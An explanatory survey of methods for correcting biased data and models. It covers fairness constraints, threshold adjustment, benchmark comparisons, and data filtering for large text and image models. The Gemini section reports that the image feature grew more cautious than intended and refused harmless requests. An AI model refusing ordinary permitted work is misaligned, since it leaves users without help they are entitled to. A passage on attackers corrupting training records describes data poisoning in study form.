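Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together. The predictor learns the task, and the adversary learns to guess a person's group from the predictor's output. What the adversary sees determines the kind of fairness:

- For demographic parity, it sees only the prediction.
- For equalized odds, it sees the prediction and the recorded label.
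- For equal opportunity, it sees predictions only for people with a positive label.

If L_P is the predictor's loss, L_A the adversary's loss and W the predictor's weights, each training step changes W according to

∇_W L_P − proj(∇_W L_P onto ∇_W L_A) − α∇_W L_A.

The first term improves the predictions. The second removes any part of that improvement that would also help the adversary, and the third makes the adversary's task harder, with α setting how strongly. In the hiring case, the 80% profile at first scores 0.80 in group A and 0.48 in group B, so the adversary can tell the groups apart. If the predictor must give both applicants the same score, the best score is the average, 0.64.

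Zhang and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, aiming for equalized odds. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences between the sexes were not statistically significant. The model missed 45% of high-earning women both before and after the correction, while the share of high-earning men it missed rose from 37% to 43%. The gap therefore narrowed almost entirely because the model got worse for men, which is a disputed way of achieving fairness.

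Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. They asked for the word that relates to "doctor" as "she" relates to "he". The top answer was "nurse" both before and after correction, but the next two changed from "nanny" and "fiancée" to "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". The method did this without changing the vectors themselves.

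The method is hard to use. Zhang and colleagues found that poor settings quickly made training diverge, and that their model drifted towards demographic parity until they increased α over time. They prove that a trained predictor will be fair, but only under assumptions that they acknowledge most neural networks do not meet.

### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl showed that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate when the training data are biased, though people often expect it to reduce accuracy. In their analysis, training with the constraint can even produce the classifier that would make the fewest errors on true labels.

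In their model, the best classifier divides each group into promising and unpromising people. Promising people are qualified with probability 1 − η and unpromising people with probability η, where η is below one half. The share of promising people and the value of η are the same in both groups. Bias then enters the records of group B in one of two ways. Under-representation bias keeps each positive example with probability β. Label bias changes each positive label to negative with probability ν. A more general version combines the two and keeps positive and negative examples at different rates, β_POS and β_NEG.

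The hiring case fits this model if 500 applicants in each group have the 80% profile and 500 have a profile with a 20% chance of being qualified. Then η is 0.2 and ν is 0.4. In group B, the reviewers marked 240 of the strong applicants and 60 of the weak ones as suitable. The table shows how many errors four possible classifiers would make among all 2,000 applicants.

| Classifier | Errors against recorded labels | Errors against true labels | Equal opportunity |
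|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong A applicants only | 500 | 700 | No |
| Accept strong applicants in both groups | 520 | 400 | Yes |
| Reject everyone | 800 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Accept everyone | 1,200 | 1,000 | Yes |

Ordinary training picks the first classifier because it fits the records best. That classifier selects 80% of qualified A applicants and no B applicants. An equal opportunity constraint rules it out, so training picks the second classifier, which makes 300 fewer real mistakes. Under the constraint, the model can't reject the strong B applicants without also rejecting the strong A applicants, whose labels are reliable.

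Blum and Stangl proved that this works whenever two conditions hold, where r is group B's share of the population:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_POS(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_NEG] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_NEG − ηβ_POS(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first condition ensures that the best classifier fits the biased records better than rejecting everyone does, and the second that it fits them better than accepting everyone does. With label bias alone, the second condition always holds and the first simplifies to 1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η). In the hiring case, η must therefore be below 0.375. The conditions are easier to meet when group B is smaller. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the constraint works however severe the bias is, as long as some positive examples remain in the data with correct labels.

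The constraint can be measured on faulty labels because the reviewers missed people at random. The 300 qualified B applicants with correct labels are a random sample of all 500. In symbols, with Ỹ for the recorded label,

P(Ŷ=1 | Ỹ=1, B) = 0.6 × P(Ŷ=1, Y=1 | B) / [0.6 × P(Y=1 | B)] = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, B).

The miss rate cancels out. On average, a model that accepts all the strong applicants selects 240 of the 300 B applicants marked suitable and 400 of the 500 who are qualified, or 80% of each group. In a single set of files, the measured rate would usually fall within about 3 percentage points of the true one.

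Equalized odds does not have this property, because it also compares acceptance rates among people marked unsuitable. The best classifier accepts 100 of the 500 such applicants in group A (20%) and 260 of the 700 in group B (37%). Most of those 260 are in fact qualified, but the classifier appears to favour group B when measured on the records, so an equalized odds constraint rules it out. Blum and Stangl's results are as follows.

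| Method | Under-representation bias | Label bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Works under the conditions | Works under the conditions | Works under the conditions |
| Equalized odds constraint | Works under the same conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting group B | Works | Works | Fails |

For label bias, Blum and Stangl raise the weight of B's positive examples until the groups' recorded rates are equal, which gives the 7 to 3 weighting described earlier for the hiring case. Reweighting fails when two errors cancel out in the recorded rate. Suppose 200 of 800 B applicants are qualified, reviewers label half of those 200 as unqualified, and two thirds of the unqualified applicants are missing from the files. Of the 400 records left, 100 are positive. That is 25%, which is also the true rate, so reweighting changes nothing even though half of the qualified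 applicants are mislabeled.

Blum and Stangl also judged demographic parity inadequate, which is clearly right when qualified people are missing from the data but too broad for label bias. If half of each group is qualified but half of B's qualified applicants never entered the files, a perfect classifier selects 50% of A's records and 33% of B's, which breaks parity. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) derived exact conditions for parity to succeed, which with label bias alone reduce to the same inequality as for equal opportunity. False labels do not change who is in the files, so the best classifier still satisfies parity, selecting 500 applicants from each group.

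### Less tidy populations

Real applicants come in more than two types. In the constrained version of the hiring case, the employer accepted people with a true chance above 62.5%, although the best threshold was 50%. Blum and Stangl's condition hides this problem because, if η is below 0.375, nobody has a chance between 37.5% and 62.5%, so both thresholds give the same decisions.

Sharma and Deshpande proved that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's model, and then relaxed the model. In one extension, η can vary from person to person, up to a limit. Another allows any mix of applicants, but lets the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided. In the hiring case, the employer could send applicants with a true chance of roughly 37.5% to 62.5% to a human reviewer, and the constrained classifier would be right about the rest. This assumes that the best classifier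 of this kind satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides. The employer would also need a way to recognise the uncertain applicants, because its files give the wrong chances for group B.

A further extension covers any family of classifiers, provided that the best one remains the best under small distortions of the data. Sharma and Deshpande also studied bias that enters repeatedly and found limits on how many rounds of bias a constraint can undo. They warn that their bias models are too simple to represent real historical and social biases accurately.

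### When errors depend on the applicant

The 0.30 threshold and the equal opportunity result both assume that the reviewers missed qualified B applicants at random. Suppose that 250 of the 500 qualified B applicants studied abroad, and that the reviewers missed 200 of these and nobody else. The totals in the files do not change, but the recorded chance is now 0.2 times the true one for B applicants who studied abroad, and accurate for those who studied at home. With a threshold of 0.30, the employer rejects every B applicant who studied abroad, since even an 80% chance appears as 16%, and accepts those who studied at home with a true chance of only 30%.

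Equal opportunity also becomes misleading. If a model selects all 250 qualified B applicants who studied at home and none who studied abroad, it selects 83% of the B applicants with a positive label (250 of 300), but only 50% of those who are qualified. The overall miss rate would not reveal this pattern, though an employer that knew about it could set a threshold of 0.10 for B applicants with foreign degrees and 0.50 for the others.

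Wrongly positive labels distort the measured rate less. Sharma and Deshpande show that, with such labels, it is a weighted average of the rates at which the model selects qualified and unqualified people. If the reviewers also passed 25 unqualified applicants from group B at random, a model that selects 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified would have a measured rate of about 75% in that group.

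Deliberate tampering is worse still. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, imagine an attacker who can replace a randomly chosen fraction α of the records with anything at all. They proved that for some learning problems, the attacker has at least an even chance of widening the gap in selection rates by

α / [2P₀(1 − P₀)(1 − α)]

or more, up to a maximum of 1, where P₀ is the smaller group's share of the population. If the attacker controls 1% of the records, that is 2 percentage points when the groups are equal in size, about 6 when the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, and 26 when it makes up 2%. More data of the same kind would not help. The attacker can also make a model unfair without reducing its accuracy, so the damage may go unnoticed for a long time.

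The result applies to pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, so it is no reason to prefer reweighing to a constraint. Konstantinov and Lampert conclude that strict data collection matters, which supports correcting data at the source. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*. They allow the classifier to ignore its prediction for some randomly chosen people and accept a fixed share of them. The loss of accuracy is then at most proportional to α under demographic parity, as it would be without a fairness constraint, and to √α under equal opportunity. Under equalized odds, the loss can stay large even when α is small.

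### Group membership and the next user

One objection to compensation is that it requires sensitive information. All three methods use group membership during training or when setting thresholds, and Agarwal and colleagues describe fair training without it as an open problem. Group-specific thresholds also require it for every new applicant, and American law forbids different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests. Supporters can reply that measuring any gap between groups also requires knowing who belongs to each. Hardt and colleagues add that a developer could set their method's thresholds from aggregate statistics alone, without seeing individual records.

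The reductions method doesn't need group membership at decision time, and adversarial training can also work without it, but the correction is then less precise. If nothing in an application reveals the group, the model has to give A and B applicants with the same profile the same score, so it cannot lower the threshold for B alone. If some features hint at the group, the model can use them to compensate. A B applicant whose file resembles those of group A may then get little help, while an A applicant whose file resembles those of group B gets help meant for group B.

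A second objection is that compensation can leave the next user of the data unaware of the fault. A company that buys the hiring files still gets 200 false labels, with no record of an earlier developer's correction. The correction can even look like a mistake when it is tested against those labels. When the employer starts accepting strong B applicants, its errors against the recorded labels rise from 500 to 520, although its real errors fall from 700 to 400. A new engineer who tests the model on those records might well remove the adjustment.

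If the data supplier later corrects the labels, the developer can make the opposite mistake by retraining the model but keeping the old threshold. The system will then accept group B applicants with a true chance of 30% while still requiring 50% from group A. A developer can guard against both errors by recording the adjustment, the fault it offsets and the data version it was made for.

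## What direct comparisons of the two approaches show

Researchers usually compare correction methods by running many of them on the same datasets and measuring how accurate and fair each model is. The data methods in these comparisons are statistical edits such as reweighing. None of the large comparisons tested having new reviewers reassess the records. They therefore compare compensating for bias through the data with compensating for it through the model, and provide little direct evidence about correcting the records.

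### Adjusting the most accurate model

After Hardt and colleagues proposed group-specific thresholds in 2016, many papers reported methods that improved on them. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt checked these reports by training more than 11,000 models. Hardt was testing rivals to a method he had helped invent, but he and Cruz published their code and results.

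They found two faults in earlier comparisons. A new method might owe its advantage to a better underlying model, which would have predicted well without any fairness correction. Many methods also equalise error rates only roughly, whereas researchers usually set thresholds to equalise them exactly, which costs more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt removed both faults with a technique they call unprocessing. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in either of the rates that equalized odds compares, and then proceeded as follows:

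1. Train 1,000 models on each dataset, some with a fairness method and some without.
2. For each model, keep the scores but choose new group-specific thresholds that maximise accuracy and ignore fairness. This is the unprocessing step, and it reveals how good the underlying scores are.
3. Pick the model that is most accurate after step 2.
4. Set that model's thresholds again, this time to maximise accuracy while keeping the gap within a limit. Repeat for a series of limits, starting at zero.
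5. On separate test data, compare the results with all 1,000 original models.

The main data came from the 2018 American Community Survey, a US census survey. The five tasks were to predict people's income, employment, health insurance, commuting time and changes of address, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. The protected groups were the four largest racial groups. Two methods changed the data. One replaced people's features with new ones that conceal group membership, and the other removed correlations between group membership and features. Three methods were applied during training, including two versions of the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues.

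At every gap size, adjusting the single most accurate model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. The methods that changed the data did poorly. The one that replaced features achieved small gaps only with a steep loss of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt found the same pattern when they compared only Black and white people, and when they used a sixth dataset, which covered medical spending.

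On three of the five census tasks, however, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. The method was the correlation remover on two tasks and the reductions method on the third. Fairness methods can therefore improve a model's predictions, even if thresholds are the best way to set the final balance between accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may partly explain the improvement, since one version of the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

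Earlier theory had given some reason to expect the main result. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best way to achieve equalized odds. Other researchers later constructed exceptions, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data about people, for which standard methods already predict well, and not images or text.

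### How far the rankings depend on the test

Later studies cast doubt on the idea that one method is best. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, compared seven methods that work during training. An earlier benchmark had ranked one of them, HSIC, first after testing each method with one set of training settings. Ganesh and colleagues varied the learning rate, the model's architecture, the random seed and the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes at once. On US census income data, HSIC did best with the original settings, but two other methods did as well or better with different ones. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the leading methods failed to train, while two adversarial methods that had been unremarkable became fair.

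HSIC also did worse on two small datasets. It estimates how strongly predictions depend on group membership by comparing people within a batch, so small batches give it few comparisons to estimate from. After Ganesh and colleagues tuned every method, several performed about equally well on almost every dataset.

Methods that look equal on average can still treat individuals differently. Ganesh and colleagues took models of similar accuracy and measured the share of people whose prediction depended on which model the developer chose. On the census income data, the share was 17% without a fairness method and between 28% and 47% with one. An applicant's result may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice by the developer.

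Results on health data are similarly mixed. In *FAIR-CARE*, Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) tested 12 methods with six kinds of model on seven datasets, using 11 measures of fairness. For most measures, they found no statistically significant difference between methods. A model predicting hospital readmission for diabetes patients met at least nine of the 11 measures before any correction, so they advise developers to check whether a model needs correction.

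Where correction was needed, the data method that most improved fairness often made predictions worse. In a model that predicted Alzheimer's disease, it reduced accuracy from 84% to 71%, while the leading training method and the leading output adjustment each kept it at about 83%. In a model for heart attack patients, the same data method reduced accuracy only from 99% to 95%, but the share of positive cases the model found fell from 96% to 36%. Accuracy stayed high because positive cases were rare.

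These losses may reflect the test setup more than any general weakness in changing data. The method ran poorly on larger datasets, so Criscuolo and colleagues gave it only the five features most closely related to the outcome. They also used default settings wherever they could, and Ganesh and colleagues showed how much settings can affect a ranking.

Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare*, found a different winner for each of three diseases:

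| Task | Best method | Where it acts | Improvement in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Adversarial training | During training | 95% |
| Stroke prediction | Reweighing | Training data | 41% |
| Alzheimer's detection | Reject option classification | Model outputs | Nearly 50% |

Reject option classification changes decisions about people whose scores are close to the cut-off, in favour of the disadvantaged group.

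The broadest recent evidence for adjusting outputs comes from a special kind of data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, trained models on synthetic records, which an algorithm generates to resemble real ones. The algorithm also adds noise to provide differential privacy. They used four datasets, three kinds of model, 12 levels of privacy and 20 random seeds, and scored each model by

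S = √(0.5(1 − U)² + 0.5m²),

where U is a measure of predictive performance, such as accuracy, and m is the gap between groups in either equal opportunity or demographic parity. A perfect model scores zero.

Output adjustment scored better than the data methods in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons, and better than the training methods in 79.2%. Its average advantage over the data methods was 0.02, about what a model with no gap would gain from 3 more percentage points of accuracy. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that output adjustment does well because it works on predictions, whereas the other methods must learn a correction from noisy records. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the advantage may be smaller with real records.

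The scoring also favoured output adjustment in some ways. In each comparison, output adjustment received the better score of two methods, reject option classification and an equalized odds adjustment, and a third, less reliable method was left out. The comparison also ignored differences in overall accuracy between groups, which fairness methods as a whole slightly widened on average. The output methods had access to some real records for tuning, which could have given them an unfair advantage, but they kept their lead when Angelozzi and Arcolezi replaced these records with private synthetic ones.

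### Scoring against biased labels

Almost all of these comparisons measure accuracy against recorded labels. If those labels are biased, a model's correct prediction about a wrongly rejected person counts as an error. Equal opportunity and equalized odds have the same problem because they depend on the same labels.

The hiring case, with its 500 strong and 500 weak applicants in each group, shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose researchers use the biased files to compare three models:

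- The first learns from the original labels and accepts only strong A applicants.
- The second learns from fully corrected labels and accepts strong applicants from both groups.
- The third uses the most accurate adjustment that satisfies equalized odds on the original labels. It accepts all strong B applicants and uses a lottery in group A, accepting 94% of strong applicants and 23% of weak ones.

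The gap in the table is the one Cruz and Hardt measured, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, recorded labels | Gap, recorded labels | Accuracy, true labels | Gap, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75% | 80 | 65% | 80 |
| Corrected training labels | 74% | 17 | 80% | 0 |
| Equalized odds adjustment | 70% | 0 | 76% | 17 |

The model with corrected training data is the most accurate and the fairest of the three, but when judged by the recorded labels it appears less accurate than the uncorrected model and less fair than the adjusted one. The false labels make the best classifier appear to favour group B, so the adjusted model accepts more unsuitable people from group A.

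This weakness matters more for some datasets than for others. Reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to who was qualified, but a hospital's record of which patients died is much more reliable. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS, a widely used dataset about reoffending among defendants in Florida, partly because of its measurement errors. Their finding is therefore most convincing for directly observable outcomes and least convincing for records of human judgement, which supporters of data correction worry about most.

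### Tests with a known bias

Researchers can avoid testing against biased labels by starting with labels they know to be correct, adding a bias of their own, training on the result and testing against the originals. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, did this with simulated data, including a simulated version of COMPAS. They trained a series of models that differed only in how strictly they enforced demographic parity. The fairer models were less accurate when scored against the biased labels but more accurate when scored against the clean ones, so the apparent loss of accuracy came from the bias in the labels.

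Wick and colleagues also studied selection bias, which arises when the training sample misrepresents the population. They added a penalty to the training objective,

C = (p̄_A − p̄_B)²,

where p̄ is the average probability of a positive result that the model gives to members of a group. They calculated this penalty on a large set of people without labels, instead of on the training sample. The method coped with both label bias and selection bias, while the other fairness methods they tested coped only with label bias. It is a compensation method that works better because someone collected more data, although nobody had to label it.

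The simulations in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) assume that the true labels are independent of group membership, so enforcing parity moves the model towards the truth. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not apply where this assumption is false. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the method also needs fair unlabelled data, and that all the experiments used synthetic data.

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, ran a similar test of Blum and Stangl's theory of equalized odds and under-representation. They generated data in which group B made up 20% of the population, removed some records and trained a simple model under the equalized odds constraint. They then measured how often the model's decisions matched those of the best classifier.

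| Fault in the training data | Training examples | Agreement with the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive B records missing | 300 | 84% |
| Some positive B records missing | 3,000 | 94% |
| Some positive B records missing | 30,000 | 98% |
| 40% of positive B records missing, and true positive rates of 80% in A and 50% in B | 30,000 | 42% (group B only) |
| 99% of all B records missing | 30,000 | 69% (group B only) |

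The first three rows, which are averages over different amounts of missing data, support the theory only for large datasets. With 3,000 examples, the model without a constraint did better whenever 20% or less of the positive B records were missing. The data were unusually hard to learn from, because even the best classifier was wrong about 40% of people, so an easier problem might need fewer examples. The fourth row is more worrying because, when the groups' true rates differed this much, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier about group B less than half the time.

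The constraint also failed under label bias, as Blum and Stangl had proved it would. Akpinar and colleagues did not test equal opportunity, the constraint Blum and Stangl recommend for biased labels. Under the conditions of the theory, adjusting thresholds after training worked about as well as the constraint. When one feature was missing for some of group B, the constraint did better because it kept the model accurate while making it a little less fair.

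The study tested a data method only once, as an illustration, by removing positive records from one group and then applying the correlation remover to the remaining data. As the bias increased, the model seemed to improve when evaluated against the biased data, but it did not improve significantly when evaluated against the true labels. The correlation remover had changed the features but had not restored the missing records.

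### Using several methods together

A developer can change both the data and the model. Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, tried nine combinations of methods on seven datasets. They measured fairness mainly as the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the other group's, so 1 means equal rates.

The benefit of a second method depended on how much unfairness the first had left. If the ratio started below 0.6 and was still below 0.8 after a data method, adding reject option classification improved it every time, but adding a training method or group-specific thresholds did not. If the data method had already brought the ratio close to 1, a second method often overcorrected and put the other group at a disadvantage. Models that started above 0.6 usually needed only one correction.

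Corrections can accumulate when methods are combined. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, being Black slightly increased the predicted risk of reoffending in the original model. After reweighing, being Black reduced the predicted risk, and each further method strengthened this effect. Nagireddy and colleagues also found that a standard explanation tool identified the features behind a model's decisions less accurately as they added methods. In Dehghani and colleagues' three medical tasks, combining methods did not consistently improve results.

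Overcorrection happens because each method fails to account for the corrections made before it. A developer who combines methods should therefore measure the remaining gap after each step and stop when it has closed.

### The missing experiment

For tabular data with trustworthy labels, the evidence favours adjusting the outputs of an accurate model. The adjustment is quick, and no other method has consistently achieved a better balance of accuracy and fairness. The simulations support the claim that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate if the groups really are equally qualified and the constraint suits the fault in the data. They do not support using equalized odds as a general remedy for bad records.

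The evidence for correcting records is mostly indirect. Compensation did badly when one group was almost absent from the data, and collecting more records is the obvious remedy. The poor results of reweighing or feature editing in some benchmarks are not evidence against reviewing the records a second time, because those methods leave false labels in place. Obermeyer and colleagues have come closest to a direct test on real data, by changing what a health-care model was trained to predict.

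A decisive test would need real cases with both an original label and a much more careful one for every person. Researchers would set aside some of the careful labels for scoring. Because careful review takes time and money, they would give each approach the same number of the remaining labels. One approach would use these to correct training records, and the other to estimate how often the original reviewers were wrong.

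In the hiring case, compensation might well work better than correcting the data when the budget is small. Suppose the employer re-examines 100 of the 700 rejected B applications and finds 29 qualified people. Allowing for sampling error, the reviewers' miss rate is between about 32% and 47%, so the right threshold for group B is between 0.27 and 0.34. Any threshold in that range requires applicants to have a true chance of being qualified of about 44% to 57%, which is close to the intended 50%. Correcting the same 100 files would remove only 29 of the 200 false labels.

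Full correction could instead perform better if the reviewers had mainly missed B applicants who studied abroad, because a single threshold for group B would not work then. The dataset should therefore include both random and concentrated errors. It must also have careful labels for people the original decision-makers rejected.

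## Large text and image models: filtering the data or training the behaviour

A language model learns by predicting the next word in billions of sentences, and an image generator learns to produce pictures that fit their captions. Unlike hiring data, their training data have no outcome labels that a reviewer could check and correct. The bias lies in the totals, such as the share of photographed executives who are men, and a single photograph of a male executive is not an error.

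There is also too much material for a second review. C4, a large collection of English web pages, contains 365 million documents. At a minute each, 3,000 people working full time would need about a year to read them. According to *AI biases as asymmetries*, the size and variety of such collections make imbalances harder to detect and measure than in ordinary labelled datasets.

Even with unlimited time, reviewers would have no single standard to apply. The share of women in pictures of "a CEO" could match their share of chief executives today or their share of the population. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two people which web sentences they would remove from training data. Their answers included removing 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities and keeping 22 because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

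Companies build many products on one base model. Removing every insult from its training data might suit a children's tutor but leave a hate-speech detector unable to recognise hate speech. Correcting the base model affects every product built on it, which is one reason European Union law gives providers of general-purpose models separate duties. But this usually requires expensive retraining, so many developers adjust the finished model instead.

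### Tools for changing the data and the model

Developers can filter the data by removing documents or images that contain a banned word or that a classifier marks as harmful. They can rebalance it by giving some examples more weight or choosing different sources. They can also add counterfactual examples, which are copies of existing examples with the group changed. For instance, if the data contains "he is a surgeon", they can add "she is a surgeon".

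Filtering counts as removing bias from the data only if the dropped material misdescribed people. Adding counterfactual examples compensates for bias, as reweighing does, because an invented sentence about a female surgeon offsets an imbalance without recording anything that happened.

The most common way to compensate for bias in the model is to fine-tune it on answers people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the answers it scores highly more likely. The reward model can also be biased. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that some reward models appear to stereotype certain groups, and that describing a person from a group in the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

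Adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "Please respond without gender stereotypes or bias", takes fewer resources than filtering the data or training the behaviour. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested this instruction along with other methods, and its main warning is that reducing one bias can make others worse.

Developers with access to a model's internals can also edit its activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text as it passes through the model's layers. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so a developer can find that direction and shift the activations along it while the model runs. *DSO* (2025) describes one advantage of this method as the ability to adjust the strength of the edit at any time, trading fairness against the model's other abilities.

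### DALL-E 2: filtering and its side effect

In 2022 OpenAI described how it had prepared hundreds of millions of captioned images to train its image generator, DALL-E 2. It used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images, and set them strictly because it is easier to teach a model something later than to remove what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, although most of those images did not break OpenAI's rules.

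To check the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with and without the filter. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it showed almost only men, while the unfiltered version had shown a mix with more men than women.

A count of caption words confirmed that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased themselves. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats both explanations. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have dropped only from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That seems too little to explain the missing female executives, so the filters may have removed a larger share of the images of women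 in some settings, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance.

OpenAI offset the effect by reweighting the images that remained:

1. Train a classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets to estimate which dataset an image came from.
2. Give each remaining image the weight P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image). An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4.
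3. Multiply the image's training loss by that weight.

The classifier was deliberately simple, because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories the filter had thinned out. With the weights, the reductions for the two words were 1% and −1%, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

Reweighting can compensate for deleted images, as it can for missing job applications, but it cannot restore the lost variety because it gives the remaining images more weight without adding new ones. It also only returned the data to its original imbalance, in which most of the executives were men. OpenAI considered that imbalance a harder problem and did not try to correct it in this work.

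### C4: what a list of banned words removed

The makers of C4 began with a copy of the web from April 2019 and dropped every page containing a word from a public list of "bad" words. The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection without this filter to see what the filter had removed.

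The list cut the number of documents by 8%, from 395 to 365 million, but the amount of text by 21%. The removed documents were therefore more than three times as long on average as those that stayed, probably because a long document is more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

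The filter was more likely to remove pages mentioning sexual orientation than pages mentioning race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Dodge and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate each document's dialect.

| Most likely dialect | Documents the list removed |
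|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The dialect model was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but the differences are large. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such data to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, and they advise against filtering with word lists. The list explains only part of the shortage. African American English made up 0.07% of the final documents, and restoring the 42% that the list removed would raise that only to about 0.1%.

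Filters still have this problem. Stranisci and colleagues tested four of them, including the list used for C4, on more recent web text. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 77% of mentions of transgender people and 49% of mentions of cisgender people. It flagged 61% of mentions of women and 47% of mentions of men. These percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they do not show how much of all writing about each group the list would remove.

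The two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text they read. They read only 500 sentences, chosen to include many that the systems disagreed on, so the figure for the whole web could be quite different. Stranisci and colleagues also tested three guardrails, which block unwanted text while a product is in use, and these flagged transgender people and women disproportionately too. Blocking outputs instead of filtering the training data therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

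### Gemini: a correction applied in the wrong place

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated pictures of people, and three weeks later it switched the feature off. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the app seemed to refuse requests for white people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that Elon Musk and other critics had accused the company of being "woke".

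Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the app to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical period. Over time the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

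The adjustment offset a real weakness of image generators in pictures of footballers, but it introduced an error in pictures of German soldiers of the 1940s, where there was none to offset. An employer would make a similar mistake by keeping a lower threshold for group B after correcting the labels. Google could have written an exception for historical images, but it would have had to foresee every kind of request that needed an exception.

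Google had made the adjustment in the app, not in Imagen 2, the underlying image model, so it could withdraw the feature without retraining anything. A mistake in the training data would have been harder to fix. Changing the data instead might not have prevented the mistake. For instance, a program that swaps "he" and "she" throughout a collection of text will also swap them in biographies of real people.

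### Experiments on training data

Few researchers can afford to train a large model several times to compare datasets. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small language models on 100 million words. Each training run took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a standard model from 2018. They measured bias by how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% meaning no preference.

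Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term made the collection 59% larger and clearly reduced bias. With longer training, the model's language skills came close to normal. Duplicating the same number of random sentences instead reduced bias only slightly, so the swapping mattered more than the extra text.

They also removed the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers had marked as toxic or hateful, which significantly reduced bias but slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much. Having a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely had surprisingly little effect, perhaps because the rewritten text carried that model's own biases. Using a language model to randomly change references to race and gender throughout the text worked best. It reduced bias more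 than gender-swapping did and slightly improved performance.

These controlled comparisons are good evidence that the content of the data causes some of the bias, but weaker evidence about today's large models. Trhlik and colleagues found that their small model responded much as BERT did to corrections made after initial training, but BERT is also tiny by current standards. Their tests also measure preferences between sentences, which correlate only weakly with bias in real tasks.

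### Models that pass direct tests

Fine-tuning changes what users see. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences such as "We are…". Completions from nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the fine-tuned models showed this bias.

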